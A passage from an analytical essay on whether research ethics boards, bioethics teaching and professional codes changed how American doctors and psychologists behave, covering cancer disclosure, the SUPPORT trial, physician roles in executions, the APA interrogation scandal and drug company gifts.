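Critics also object to the spread of review into harmless work. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials wrote rules with medical experiments in mind and then extended them to interviews and surveys, with little evidence of harm and little consultation of social scientists. Officials conceded part of this point when they revised the Common Rule to stop counting oral history, journalism and biography as research. In medicine, the best-known example is a programme that used checklists to reduce catheter infections in Michigan's intensive care units. In 2007 OHRP decided that the programme was research and should have had proper board review, but it retreated the following year after a public outcry.

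The best-supported complaint is that paperwork has replaced judgement. Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which uses the study to argue that the system is deeply flawed, reports that the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of reviews. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21 per cent of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Members may have considered these matters privately before the meeting, but it is odd for panels that exist to weigh risks to focus on the wording of forms.

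### Deterrence, and how to test it

Defenders can reply that a board that rejects almost nothing may be working very well, because its most valuable effect is to deter unethical proposals, and its minutes don't record the proposals that researchers never make. A researcher who knows that a committee will read the plan doesn't propose to inject cancer cells into patients without telling them.

The history gives some support to the view that compulsory ethics boards reduced open abuse of research subjects. Beecher could collect his cases of unethical research largely from published papers, whose writers evidently saw nothing to hide. Researchers today would struggle to publish such work, partly because medical journals normally require a board's approval, which gives journals and other gatekeepers something simple to check. But over the same years doctors also became franker with patients in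 ordinary treatment, and lawsuits and press scrutiny grew. Open abuse might therefore have declined without boards, although probably more slowly.

Boards also fail when researchers are not hiding anything. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial called SUPPORT assigned premature babies at 22 American sites to higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. The babies on lower oxygen had less eye disease and more deaths. In 2013 OHRP found that the consent form approved by the lead site's board did not describe the reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. Prominent researchers and bioethicists defended the trial, while others sided with OHRP. OHRP put its enforcement on hold until it could write guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk, which it had still not finished ten years later. When specialists can't agree on whether a board made a mistake, it is hard to count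 the mistakes boards prevent.

A decisive trial would also have to be very large. Suppose one unreviewed study in a thousand would seriously wrong its subjects, and review halves this rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter would need roughly 47,000 reviewed studies and 47,000 unreviewed ones. In October 2022, just over 21,000 registered studies were recruiting subjects in the United States.

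Smaller tests are feasible. Defenders could send boards invented protocols with serious flaws and show that the boards catch more of them than a few colleagues do when reading the same protocols informally. They could also test whether subjects understand a study better after a board has rewritten the consent form. Critics could examine the research that the 2018 revision released from review and show that complaints and injuries didn't rise. They would also need to count only the delays that held a study up. AEREO, a research consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that scholars have studied the burdens of review well and its benefits very little, partly because harms that didn't happen are hard to count.

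### Less oversight since 2025

The federal government has begun to loosen its supervision without doing any of these tests. SACHRP ceased to exist on 31 March 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page. OHRP had about 21 staff in the years before GAO's report, three or four of them in compliance. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says about 10 remained after the 2025 cuts and that full staffing would be about 40. OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job after six months. She had just arranged for another department to pay for someone to study parts of the revised Common Rule (Defino, 2025, *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*).

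In an office of this size, one serious case can take up most of the compliance team's time. In 2021 OHRP learned of a suicide in a study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, and its investigators found failures throughout the institute, including in how its board reviewed research. The former head of compliance said the case took up 60 to 70 per cent of her team's time, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. OHRP halted all HHS-funded clinical research at the institute in June 2023. PureSource News reports that the office lifted the ban in October 2024, and that a site visit required under a later agreement has not taken place.

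The rules may loosen too. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a revision of the Common Rule that would exempt more low-risk research and lighten the review of trivial changes to protocols. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a hostile account, quotes HHS's argument that the current rules can impede both subjects' safety and scientific breakthroughs. It also reports a plan to redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure that boards must guard against when subjects are vulnerable. HHS had not published the proposal by late September 2026. In June it announced Operation TrialBlazer, a drive to speed up American clinical research, which Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026) describes as a response to a competitiveness problem.

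The FDA plans to increase its oversight of commercial ethics boards. It found that these independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it chose to inspect, so it now intends to visit each one at least once every five years.

### Shared values or mere compliance?

Ethics boards have made researchers submit protocols and collect signatures, which most did not do in 1960. It is much less clear whether researchers would continue without the requirement, since hardly anyone has tracked their attitudes over time.

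In *Scientists Behaving Badly* (2005), Martinson, Anderson and de Vries asked several thousand scientists with federal health grants about their own misconduct. In the previous three years, 0.3 per cent admitted to ignoring major requirements for human subjects, and 7.6 per cent admitted to getting around minor ones. That is roughly what one would expect if scientists believed in the central principles and merely tolerated the paperwork. However, people are less willing to confess serious offences, even anonymously, and many of the scientists didn't study people. Schrag's historians fit the same pattern, because someone can object to needing a committee's permission for an interview and still fully believe in being honest with the person interviewed.

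Universities kept paying for their boards even though routine inspections were rare. At OHRP's pace between 2010 and 2021, each organisation under its supervision would have received a routine visit about once in 680 years, so fear of these visits can't explain much of the compliance. Some university staff surely believe in the work, but a university also has reason to fear a rare penalty that would stop all its studies, as happened at Duke and Hopkins. The administrators hired after those shutdowns also had reason to keep the procedures going once enforcement slackened.

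In April 2025, AEREO, PRIM&R, AAHRPP and CARE-Q published *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)*, a joint defence of the office that urged the administration to protect and restore it. These groups study, train and accredit the people who run review boards. The boards have clearly produced a profession that values ethics review, but it is largely separate from the profession the boards were meant to reform.

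## How did bioethics reach ordinary doctors, and did it change how they treated patients?

Ethics boards govern research, which most doctors never do. The people who set out to change ordinary medical care came mainly from bioethics, a field in which philosophers, theologians, lawyers and doctors study moral questions in medicine and biology. The field took shape in the United States around 1970, and within about fifteen years most American medical schools required their students to study it. Over roughly the same period, American doctors gave up one of their oldest habits, hiding a cancer diagnosis from the patient. It is less clear that the teaching had much to do with this change in practice.

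### Two institutes and their funders

The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, near New York City, in 1969. John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation, the donor Elizabeth Dollard and the federal National Endowment for the Humanities paid for most of its early work. Callahan had expected to employ four or five people, but by the end of the 1970s he had fifteen and a budget of nearly $1 million a year. The centre ran summer workshops, where many people got their first systematic training in bioethics, and published the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal.

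In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in Washington. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, who built a research library, edited an encyclopedia and produced television programmes. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher there, was the main author of the Belmont Report. Over the same years he and a colleague, James Childress, wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), a textbook built on four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

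In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser roughly estimates early funding for bioethics at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for the young field of AI risk. He thinks the money probably played a major part in "completely revolutionizing" medical ethics, and that the field would have grown much more slowly without it, though he admits this is hard to know. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, whose history of bioethics he quotes, believe the field would have been "stillborn" without grants, but they knew of no research that tracked its funding over time.

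According to Callahan, the large national foundations lost interest in bioethics after the 1980s, and none regularly funded it again. The field survived, probably because medical schools and hospitals by then employed bioethicists themselves.

### The gap that doctors left

Many leading doctors didn't want this help. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on whether to create a national commission on medicine and ethics. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him a commission would be "an insult to your doctors". Barnard's teacher, the surgeon Owen Wangensteen, could not see what theologians, lawyers or philosophers would contribute.

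Robert Baker, a philosopher and historian of medicine, explains in *Before Bioethics* (2013) why the outsiders won anyway. From 1903 until the 1970s, the AMA left each doctor to interpret the profession's standards. New machines then raised questions that no doctor could settle alone, such as who should get scarce dialysis, or whether a patient on a ventilator is dead once their brain has stopped working. Officials and judges needed answers, and because the AMA offered none with any authority, they turned to what Baker calls a "hodgepodge" of ex-theologians, lawyers, philosophers and others.

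Baker points out that Europe had the same machines, but its medical associations had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. In Britain, the National Health Service quietly kept older patients off dialysis.

This comparison is the best part of Baker's case, because it rules out new technology as a sufficient explanation. In *The rise and fall and rise again of bioethics*, the chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics objects that the usual American story overlooks the Nuremberg Code and the declarations of Geneva and Helsinki. But the World Medical Association wrote both declarations, which rather supports Baker's picture of doctors elsewhere keeping control of their own ethics. A better objection is that the AMA wasn't completely silent, since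 it had adopted consent rules for research in 1946, even if few members noticed.

The historian James Mohr, in a review titled *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, adds that the bioethicists' answers were convenient because the concept of brain death and the practice of informed consent let medicine carry on without costly disputes and gave hospitals some legal cover. Doctors could follow the new rules without agreeing with them. Mohr also complains that Baker's book contains almost nothing about how formal ethics affected everyday doctors' behavior.

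### Courses and committees

In 1972, 94 of 102 American medical schools replied to a survey about ethics teaching. None required a course in it, and fifteen taught no medical ethics at all. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required a course in the first two years, and a 2008 survey found an ethics requirement at all 59 schools in its data. Publishers had no market for textbooks while no school required the subject, so teachers who suddenly needed one used Beauchamp and Childress. A generation of students learned to discuss cases using the four principles rather than the AMA's code. These surveys don't show whether the courses affected what doctors later did.

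Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. These are groups of doctors, nurses and others who advise on hard cases, such as whether to withdraw a ventilator. Baker cites a survey in which only 4.3 per cent of hospitals with more than 200 beds had one in 1983. The figure for all American hospitals was about 1 per cent, according to *Hospital/clinical ethics committees' notion*, a review of research on the committees. That year the President's Commission, a federal body on medical ethics, encouraged hospitals to set up committees and published a model law for doing so. Baker reports that 60 per cent had one by 1985, though that survey and the 1983 one he cites may not have covered the same kinds of hospital. In 1988 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began to require a committee or an equivalent. By 1999, 93 per cent of hospitals had a committee, according to *Health care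 ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*.

If Baker's figures are even roughly right, most of the growth in committees came before the accreditor acted. Hospitals had another motive, since a committee gave them some protection if a decision to stop treatment went to court. Israel, by contrast, made committees compulsory in 1996 and gave them legally binding powers. *From statutory mandate to institutional integration* (Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly twenty years later the state comptroller found the law widely under-implemented, and that in 2018 the health ministry had to issue a directive on how committees should work.

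All of these figures measure adoption, and a hospital can have a committee that no doctor consults. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist who wrote a history of the field, remarked that the early committees had no well-defined task beyond thinking about ethics.

### Telling patients they have cancer

The clearest evidence about what doctors believed concerns honesty with patients. The AMA's first code, in 1847, advised doctors to avoid "gloomy prognostications" with patients but let them tell the relatives (Salon, 2012). In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of over 200 doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, in which about 90 per cent still preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Those who did tell patients often avoided the word "cancer", according to CancerNetwork.

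In 1977, Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 per cent preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979).

Only 38 per cent of the doctors replied, and those who favoured telling patients their diagnosis may have been keener to reply. But even if all 435 who didn't reply would have hidden the diagnosis, about 37 per cent of the staff would have preferred to tell, nearly four times the share in Oken's survey. The two groups also worked in different hospitals, and neither represented the whole country. These are reasons to doubt the exact size of the reversal, but hardly reasons to doubt that it happened.

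Turnover could explain part of the reversal, since sixteen years is long enough for younger doctors to replace many who retired, but it can't easily explain all of it. Suppose the two hospitals were alike, 80 of every 100 doctors were new by 1977, and every newcomer favoured telling patients. For the total to reach 97 per cent, 17 of the remaining 20 doctors would also have to favour it, up from only two before.

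Both surveys measured stated values. The best evidence of practice from the time is *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report by the President's Commission. In its national survey, 98 per cent of doctors said they always or usually discussed the diagnosis and prognosis with patients, while 78 per cent of the public said their own doctors did. Even the lower figure would be surprising if doctors still felt as Oken's had. The commission also sent observers into hospitals, who found that doctors often went ahead with treatment after discussing little or nothing about it or the alternatives. One nurse told a surgical patient who disliked the idea of a nose tube, "Like it or not, you don't have any choice."

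### Why doctors changed their minds

Doctors' explanations do little to show why their views changed. In both surveys, they mostly credited clinical experience, though the earlier group favored concealing a diagnosis and the 1977 group favored disclosing it. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still acting on emotional conviction rather than research. The 1977 group did give more weight to medical school and hospital training than the earlier group had.

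It is hard to credit bioethics with this change, because most of the channels through which it reached ordinary doctors opened after they had changed their minds. No school that answered the 1972 survey required an ethics course, so few of the doctors in the 1977 survey can have taken one. The main textbook appeared two years after that survey, and ethics committees were still rare in 1983. The AMA's code did not mention honest dealing with patients until 1980, according to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*. Bioethicists may still have influenced doctors earlier through articles and the press.

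The law fits the dates better. In 1972, in *Canterbury v. Spence*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would want to know about. Federal grant rules had required consent from research subjects since 1966, which made it hard to enrol patients in a cancer trial without telling them they had cancer. Better treatment was probably a cause too. In 1961 most people thought of cancer as a death sentence, but by 1977 doctors could cure many patients with Hodgkin's disease or childhood leukaemia. It became kinder to tell patients their diagnosis, and they needed to understand why they should put up with months of harsh drugs.

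Other rich countries had the same drugs, however, and many of their doctors kept quiet about the diagnosis for much longer. For *Psychosocial issues* (1987), Holland, Geary and colleagues asked cancer specialists in 20 countries in 1984 what share of their colleagues used the word "cancer" with patients. Respondents in France, Italy, Spain and Japan estimated under 40 per cent, while those in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Nordic countries estimated over 80 per cent. These are guesses by 90 people, four or five to a country, but other studies support them. A British survey from the same year, cited in *Information needs of cancer patients in west Scotland*, found that 44 per cent of consultants and 25 per cent of general practitioners told cancer patients the truth. In a 1991 Italian study of 1,171 women with operable breast cancer, described in *In the Literature* (1999), only 47 per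 cent said their doctors had told them they had cancer, so surgeons evidently could treat the disease without naming it.

The Dutch result makes it harder to credit bioethicists with the American change. Baker gives the Netherlands and Britain as examples of countries where doctors kept bioethicists on the margins. Yet Dutch doctors appear to have become about as open as American doctors, while British doctors were much slower to change. Who controlled medical ethics therefore doesn't seem to have determined how open doctors became.

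Patients' expectations probably mattered more. In the President's Commission's survey, 96 per cent of the public said they would want to know if they had cancer. Most of the specialists whom Holland and colleagues questioned saw a trend towards telling patients, and attributed it to better-informed patients with higher expectations as well as to franker doctors. Expectations also differ among people who live under the same laws and near the same hospitals. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles. They found that 87 per cent of European Americans and 88 per cent of African Americans thought a doctor should tell a patient about cancer that had spread, compared with 65 per cent of Mexican Americans and 47 per cent of Korean Americans.

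Historians haven't separated these causes. *The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine* (Sisk, Frankel and colleagues, 2016) describes many pressures on doctors over two centuries. Most likely, patients began to demand the truth as treatment made it easier to bear, and the law then made it risky for doctors to withhold it. Advocacy still played a part, but much of it was aimed at patients and hospitals. Welfare activists pressed hospitals to recognise patients' rights from 1970, and First Lady Betty Ford spoke publicly about her breast cancer in 1974. Such advocacy could change what doctors did without first persuading them.

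### How far the change went

In the United States, the new practice of telling patients they have cancer has lasted for about half a century. It continued after the early foundations left and nearly every doctor in both surveys retired. But it hasn't been tested by a period when telling patients went against doctors' interests. A doctor who hid a cancer diagnosis today would risk a lawsuit, and would probably fail anyway, since federal rules now let most patients read their test results online as soon as the laboratory releases them.

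Doctors have changed much less in whether they tell patients how long they have to live. In the commission's survey, 85 per cent of the public said they would want a realistic estimate if they had a cancer that usually kills within a year, but only 13 per cent of doctors said they would give a patient with advanced lung cancer a straight statistical prognosis. Two decades later Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life*, asked doctors what they would tell particular hospice patients who wanted an estimate. The doctors said they would give their honest best guess 37 per cent of the time. Older doctors were less willing to give one, and the researchers suspected that this reflected their training in the 1950s and 1960s (UChicago Medicine, *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients*). If so, some of the change that persuasion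 has not achieved may come as older doctors retire.

Openness with patients has spread unevenly outside the United States. Japanese doctors gradually began disclosing cancer diagnoses in the early 1990s, but many still conceal the prognosis, according to *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*. Italy's medical code and a 2017 law support the patient's right to know, yet *Lack of Truth-Telling in Palliative Care and Its Effects among Nurses* reports that some staff still hide the truth from dying patients.

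### The SUPPORT trial

By the late 1980s American doctors had largely accepted that dying patients should have a say in their care. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) describes SUPPORT, a very large experiment that tested whether better information would help doctors act on that principle. The study, which is unrelated to the oxygen trial of the same name, took place in five teaching hospitals and covered patients with any of nine life-threatening conditions, about half of whom died within six months.

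For two years the researchers observed the care of 4,301 patients without trying to change it. When a patient wanted to avoid resuscitation, the doctor knew in only 47 per cent of cases. Doctors wrote nearly half of all do-not-resuscitate orders in the last two days of the patient's life. Relatives said that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate or severe pain at least half the time.

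The researchers then ran a trial with 4,804 more patients. They randomly assigned groups of doctors, by specialty, to carry on as usual or to get help. The doctors who got help received estimates of each patient's chances of survival and of serious disability, and of the likely outcome of resuscitation. A specially trained nurse met patients and families, found out what they wanted and told the doctors, encouraged attention to pain, and helped everyone plan ahead.

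The assistance changed almost nothing. Forty per cent of patients in the assisted group discussed resuscitation with their doctors, compared with 37 per cent of the others. Do-not-resuscitate orders were no more common and came no earlier. Patients spent as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died, and reported pain was, if anything, slightly worse. Doctors may have become a little better at knowing who wanted to avoid resuscitation, but the difference could have been due to chance.

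The project cost $29 million. In cash terms, that was more than Muehlhauser's top estimate for founding the whole field of bioethics, though prices had roughly doubled or more in between. Critics gave many explanations for the failure, including that doctors ignored the nurses, that the help was too polite and that it came too late in each illness. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, examined ten such explanations and found none of them adequate. Several of these researchers had worked on the trial, so they had some reason to defend its design, but they also had good reason to want a simple, fixable fault.

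SUPPORT counts against the hope that doctors who hold the right values need only better information to act on them. It can't show that trying to change doctors' values is useless, because it didn't try to change them. Teaching hospitals keep treating patients by default, and someone has to make and defend the decision to stop. Connors and colleagues concluded that improvement might need "more proactive and forceful measures".

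Hospital teams specialising in palliative care, which relieves symptoms and helps patients plan, were almost unknown when the SUPPORT trial ended and very common fifteen years later. Hospice use also rose markedly. In GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later* (2010), the physician Ken Covinsky partly credited the shock of the trial's failure for these changes, but he suspected that communication and pain in hospitals were not much better than before.

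### Being ready when the courts call

Bioethicists didn't start the clearest change in doctors' values and couldn't easily change care of the dying, but Muehlhauser argues that they gained influence by being ready when government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s. They had already spent years on questions that doctors had neglected, so officials treated them as the experts. The early laws and rulings continued to shape medicine long afterwards. If he is right, advocates should train people and write texts before a crisis, because officials in a hurry will use whatever exists.

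Beauchamp and Childress's textbook is good evidence for the argument. Schools needed something to teach from and had almost no alternative, and the book's four principles became the profession's everyday vocabulary. The Belmont Report is less clear evidence, because Beauchamp joined the commission's staff in December 1976, while he and Childress were still writing the book. The commission therefore got a trained philosopher and a half-finished theory, which may be all that readiness usually means.

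Court cases are weaker evidence. *Canterbury v. Spence* was decided when the Kennedy Institute was about a year old, and the judges relied on older law about a patient's right to decide what happens to his own body. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a permanent coma-like state, to have her ventilator withdrawn if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she would not recover. The judges took the idea of a committee from a law review article by Karen Teel, a paediatrician. As the argument predicts, the article was already available when the judges needed it, but Teel was not part of the new institutes.

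Without bioethicists, Congress would still have had to respond to Tuskegee, and its commission would have hired others, perhaps doctors or lawyers. They might have written less about autonomy and more about professional judgement, as Beecher had in his version of the Army's rules. Being ready probably gave bioethicists a good deal of influence over the content of the rules, but much less over whether there would be any.

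Muehlhauser concedes that luck also plays a part. Some fields presumably prepare for a crisis that never comes, and few people write their histories. He looked briefly at two fields that grew poorly, cryonics (freezing people who have just died in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (an attempt to build machines from individual molecules). Advocates of both courted the public before they had done much science, and made scientists in neighbouring fields hostile by disparaging them. Bioethicists also annoyed the established experts, but they didn't need the experts' goodwill, because courts, Congress and hospital accreditors could impose bioethicists' ideas on reluctant doctors.

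## Do doctors follow their codes when money or the state pulls the other way?

American doctors today have little to lose by telling patients that they have cancer, but other professional duties have met more resistance. Governments have wanted doctors to help with executions and psychologists to help with interrogations. Drug companies have given doctors gifts in the hope of selling more drugs, and many American doctors earn more when they order more tests.

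### Executions

The American Medical Association (AMA) first told doctors to stay out of executions in 1980, two years before the first lethal injection. Its current rule, set out in *Capital Punishment*, allows doctors to support the death penalty but not to help carry it out. They may not choose injection sites, start intravenous lines, prepare the drugs, monitor the prisoner's vital signs or give technical advice. They may relieve a prisoner's suffering beforehand and certify the death once someone else has declared it.

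*Doctors who aid in executions unlikely to face sanctions* (O'Reilly, 2010) reports that nearly all states with the death penalty called for doctors to play some part in executions. Some doctors agree with the states. In the three-drug method that most states then used, the second drug paralysed the prisoner, so if the sedative failed he could die in agony without witnesses noticing. *In the execution chamber* (Robeznieks, 2004) quotes Kenneth Baum, a doctor and lawyer who opposes the death penalty but thinks that a doctor who stays away is abandoning a dying patient.

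Farber, Davis and colleagues' *Physicians' attitudes about involvement in lethal injection for capital punishment* (2000) asked doctors about eight acts that the AMA forbids. Of the 482 who replied, 80 per cent found at least one of the acts acceptable, and 43 per cent accepted injecting the lethal drugs. Farber and colleagues' follow-up survey, *Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection* (2001), asked 1,000 randomly chosen doctors what they would do themselves, and 413 replied, according to Discover's *To Help or at Least to Do No Harm*. Forty-one per cent said they would perform at least one forbidden act, and 25 per cent said five or more. Only 3 per cent knew of any guidelines on the subject.

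Doctors willing to take part in executions were more likely to favour the death penalty, but also more likely to feel they had a duty to society. Many of them had therefore reached a different ethical conclusion from the AMA's, without knowing the AMA had one, rather than setting ethics aside.

Saying yes on a questionnaire is easier than taking part in an execution, and probably few of these doctors have ever been asked to do so. But a state needs only one or two doctors for its execution team, so even if advocates persuaded 99 per cent of the profession to refuse, the remaining 1 per cent would be more than enough.

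In one case, an appeal to conscience seemed to work. In June 2006 a federal judge ordered Missouri to have a board-certified anaesthesiologist make sure that prisoners being executed were unconscious. Four days later the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists wrote to its 40,000 members, urging them to "steer clear" of executions. The Los Angeles Times' *Missouri Says It Can't Find Execution Doctor* reports that the state said it had written to 298 anaesthesiologists and none had accepted. But nobody knows whether any would have accepted without the society's letter, and the anaesthesiologists lost nothing by refusing.

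In February 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists, adopted the AMA's rule as its own. According to its commentary, *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014), it may revoke the certificate of anyone who takes part in a lethal injection. Few hospitals would let an anaesthesiologist work after losing it. Truthout's *Practicing Medicine on Death Row* found no hard data on whether the threat worked, only anonymous anaesthesiologists online who expected it to deter people.

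Missouri had already shielded its execution team from such threats. In 2006 a newspaper identified Alan Doerhoff, a surgeon who had helped with more than 50 of the state's executions. Two hospitals had revoked his privileges, and he later testified that he sometimes gave prisoners less sedative than the protocol required. Legislators responded with a statute, reproduced by FindLaw, that keeps team members' identities secret, lets them sue anyone who exposes them, and bars licensing boards from disciplining them. The state also paid them in cash, mostly in envelopes of $100 bills, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Missouri Paid More Than $250,000 in Cash to Executioners*.

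By 2013 Missouri's execution team included a board-certified anaesthesiologist whom the public knew only as M3. In its *Letter to American Board of Anesthesiology* (2013), the ACLU of Eastern Missouri asked the board to suspend M3's certificate. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctors assist in executions despite ethics rules* (2014) reports that the board said it could not act without a name. The threat of losing certification may still have deterred other anaesthesiologists, but it didn't stop Missouri from finding one.

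State licensing boards had even less power. The lawyer Ty Alper reviewed the rules in all 50 states for *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* and found that only seven states with the death penalty had written the AMA's code into their own rules. As of 2010, no board had disciplined a doctor over an execution. North Carolina's board threatened to do so in 2007, but the state's supreme court overruled it two years later. Executions there had stopped in August 2006, before the board's threat, and a separate lawsuit kept them on hold after the ruling, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation* (2025).

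Embarrassment has sometimes stopped doctors from taking part in executions when boards could not. Hothur Rao, a doctor in Georgia, told Robeznieks that he had stopped monitoring executions because there was "too much harassment", though he still had no objection to the death penalty.

The AMA's rule may have done more to change which doctors take part in executions than to keep doctors out. In May 2026 Tennessee called off the execution of Tony Carruthers after staff had spent more than an hour trying to place intravenous lines. Mark Fowler, a doctor under contract to the state, had tried and failed to insert one in a large vein in Carruthers's chest. The Nashville Banner's *Questions raised about the doctor who was overseeing Tony Carruthers' execution* reports that Fowler had not done the procedure since 2013 and had no hospital privileges, so he could not lose them for taking part. According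 to the Nashville Scene, he says he takes part to reduce suffering.

More than 40 doctors and nurses then asked the governor to pause executions and remove health workers from them. They argued in their letter that a state that needs doctors to break their code will end up with unscrupulous ones. NPR's *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics* (2026) reports that the governor refused. Fowler told NPR that the doctor's only role is to declare the prisoner dead, but the AMA forbids that too.

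### Interrogations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, psychologists helped the CIA and the American military run harsh interrogations. The Justice Department declared the CIA's methods lawful partly because health professionals were monitoring them, according to the Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy*.

In June 2005 the American Psychological Association convened a task force on the ethics of psychologists' involvement in national security interrogations. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. Over a weekend, the task force concluded that psychologists could ethically assist, in part by keeping the interrogations safe. The association's board adopted the report within days as an emergency measure.

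Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, took a stricter line. In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part directly in interrogations. The next month, Pentagon officials announced that they would now seek interrogation advice from psychologists but not psychiatrists (*Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations*, Psychiatric News, 2006). The rule may have kept psychiatrists out, but the Pentagon could get the same help from psychologists.

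Many psychologists objected to their association's policy. Some withheld their dues, and a small group of activists spent years publicising the task force's military ties. In 2008 they forced a ballot of the members, who voted 8,792 to 6,157 to keep psychologists out of sites that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for a human rights group. The association's leaders treated the result as a policy that the ethics office could not enforce, and military psychologists stayed at Guantánamo for another seven years. Aalbers and Teo, in *The American Psychological Association and the torture complex*, accuse the association's staff of deliberately keeping its ethics policy compatible with the Pentagon's. Aalbers supported the ban, so he isn't neutral, but an outside investigator had reached much the same conclusion.

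That investigator was David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor whom the association hired after a book by the reporter James Risen accused it of collusion. His *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015) found that association officials had worked with Defense Department officials to keep the ethical guidelines loose, partly to please the department, which employs many psychologists. The association dismissed its ethics director, and other senior officials resigned. The ethics director and four other psychologists named in the report denied wrongdoing and sued for defamation, according to The Intercept's *Psychologists Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo Amid Heated Debate Over Torture* (2018).

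In August 2015 the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. The ban also kept military psychologists from treating detainees at sites, such as Guantánamo, that the United Nations considered in breach of human rights law. By the end of the year the general responsible for Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from all work with detainees, without any licensing board having to punish anyone. The Miami Herald notes that many states use the association's code in licensing psychologists, and a spokeswoman for the general's command said he would not put their credentials at risk.

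This changed practice, but only slightly. About a dozen psychologists served at Guantánamo during 2015, and the military told the Miami Herald that it no longer interrogated anyone there. Psychiatrists, nurses and medical corpsmen took over the detainees' mental health care. President Obama had ended the CIA's programme in 2009, so the ban came at least six years too late to stop the conduct that had prompted it.

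The ban has survived some pressure. In January 2016 the Defense Department asked the association to lift it, warning that the ban could hurt recruitment, according to the ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*. In 2018 military psychologists proposed letting colleagues treat detainees again, and the council refused by two to one. Neither episode shows what psychologists would do after another major attack, when the government might badly want their help and much of the public might agree.

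### Gifts from drug companies

Doctors who accept a free lunch from a drug company often think it doesn't affect them. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee surveyed 105 trainee doctors in San Francisco for *Of Principles and Pens* (2001). Sixty-one per cent said drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent thought the same of other doctors.

The AMA has had guidelines on gifts to doctors since 1990. They allowed gifts of modest value that benefited patients, such as textbooks. In 2001 the AMA began a campaign to publicize the guidelines, and drug companies paid for much of it.

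Medical students pushed for stricter rules. In 2002 the American Medical Student Association began its PharmFree campaign, and in 2007 it started grading medical schools from A to F on their rules about industry. At Harvard, a first-year student named Matt Zerden noticed that a lecturer praised cholesterol drugs and seemed to belittle a student who asked about side effects. Zerden looked him up and found that he was a paid consultant to ten drug companies, five of which made cholesterol drugs. Duff Wilson reported this in the New York Times in *Harvard Medical School in Ethics Quandary* (2009), and noted that the association had given Harvard an F. Harvard tightened its rules the following year.

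The number of schools earning an A or a B rose from 21 of 150 in 2008 to 102 of 152 in 2012. The grades were probably one cause, since deans don't want their schools to fail publicly. But the Association of American Medical Colleges also recommended strict limits in 2008, and a Senate investigation was exposing professors who had hidden industry payments.

Stricter gift policies seem to affect what doctors prescribe. *Medical School Gift Restriction Policies and Physician Prescribing of Newly Marketed Psychotropic Medications* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) studied 14 schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. It compared prescribing by doctors who graduated before and after each policy began, then made the same comparison for graduates of the same years at similar schools without a policy. The difference between the two results excludes any trend that affected all schools alike.

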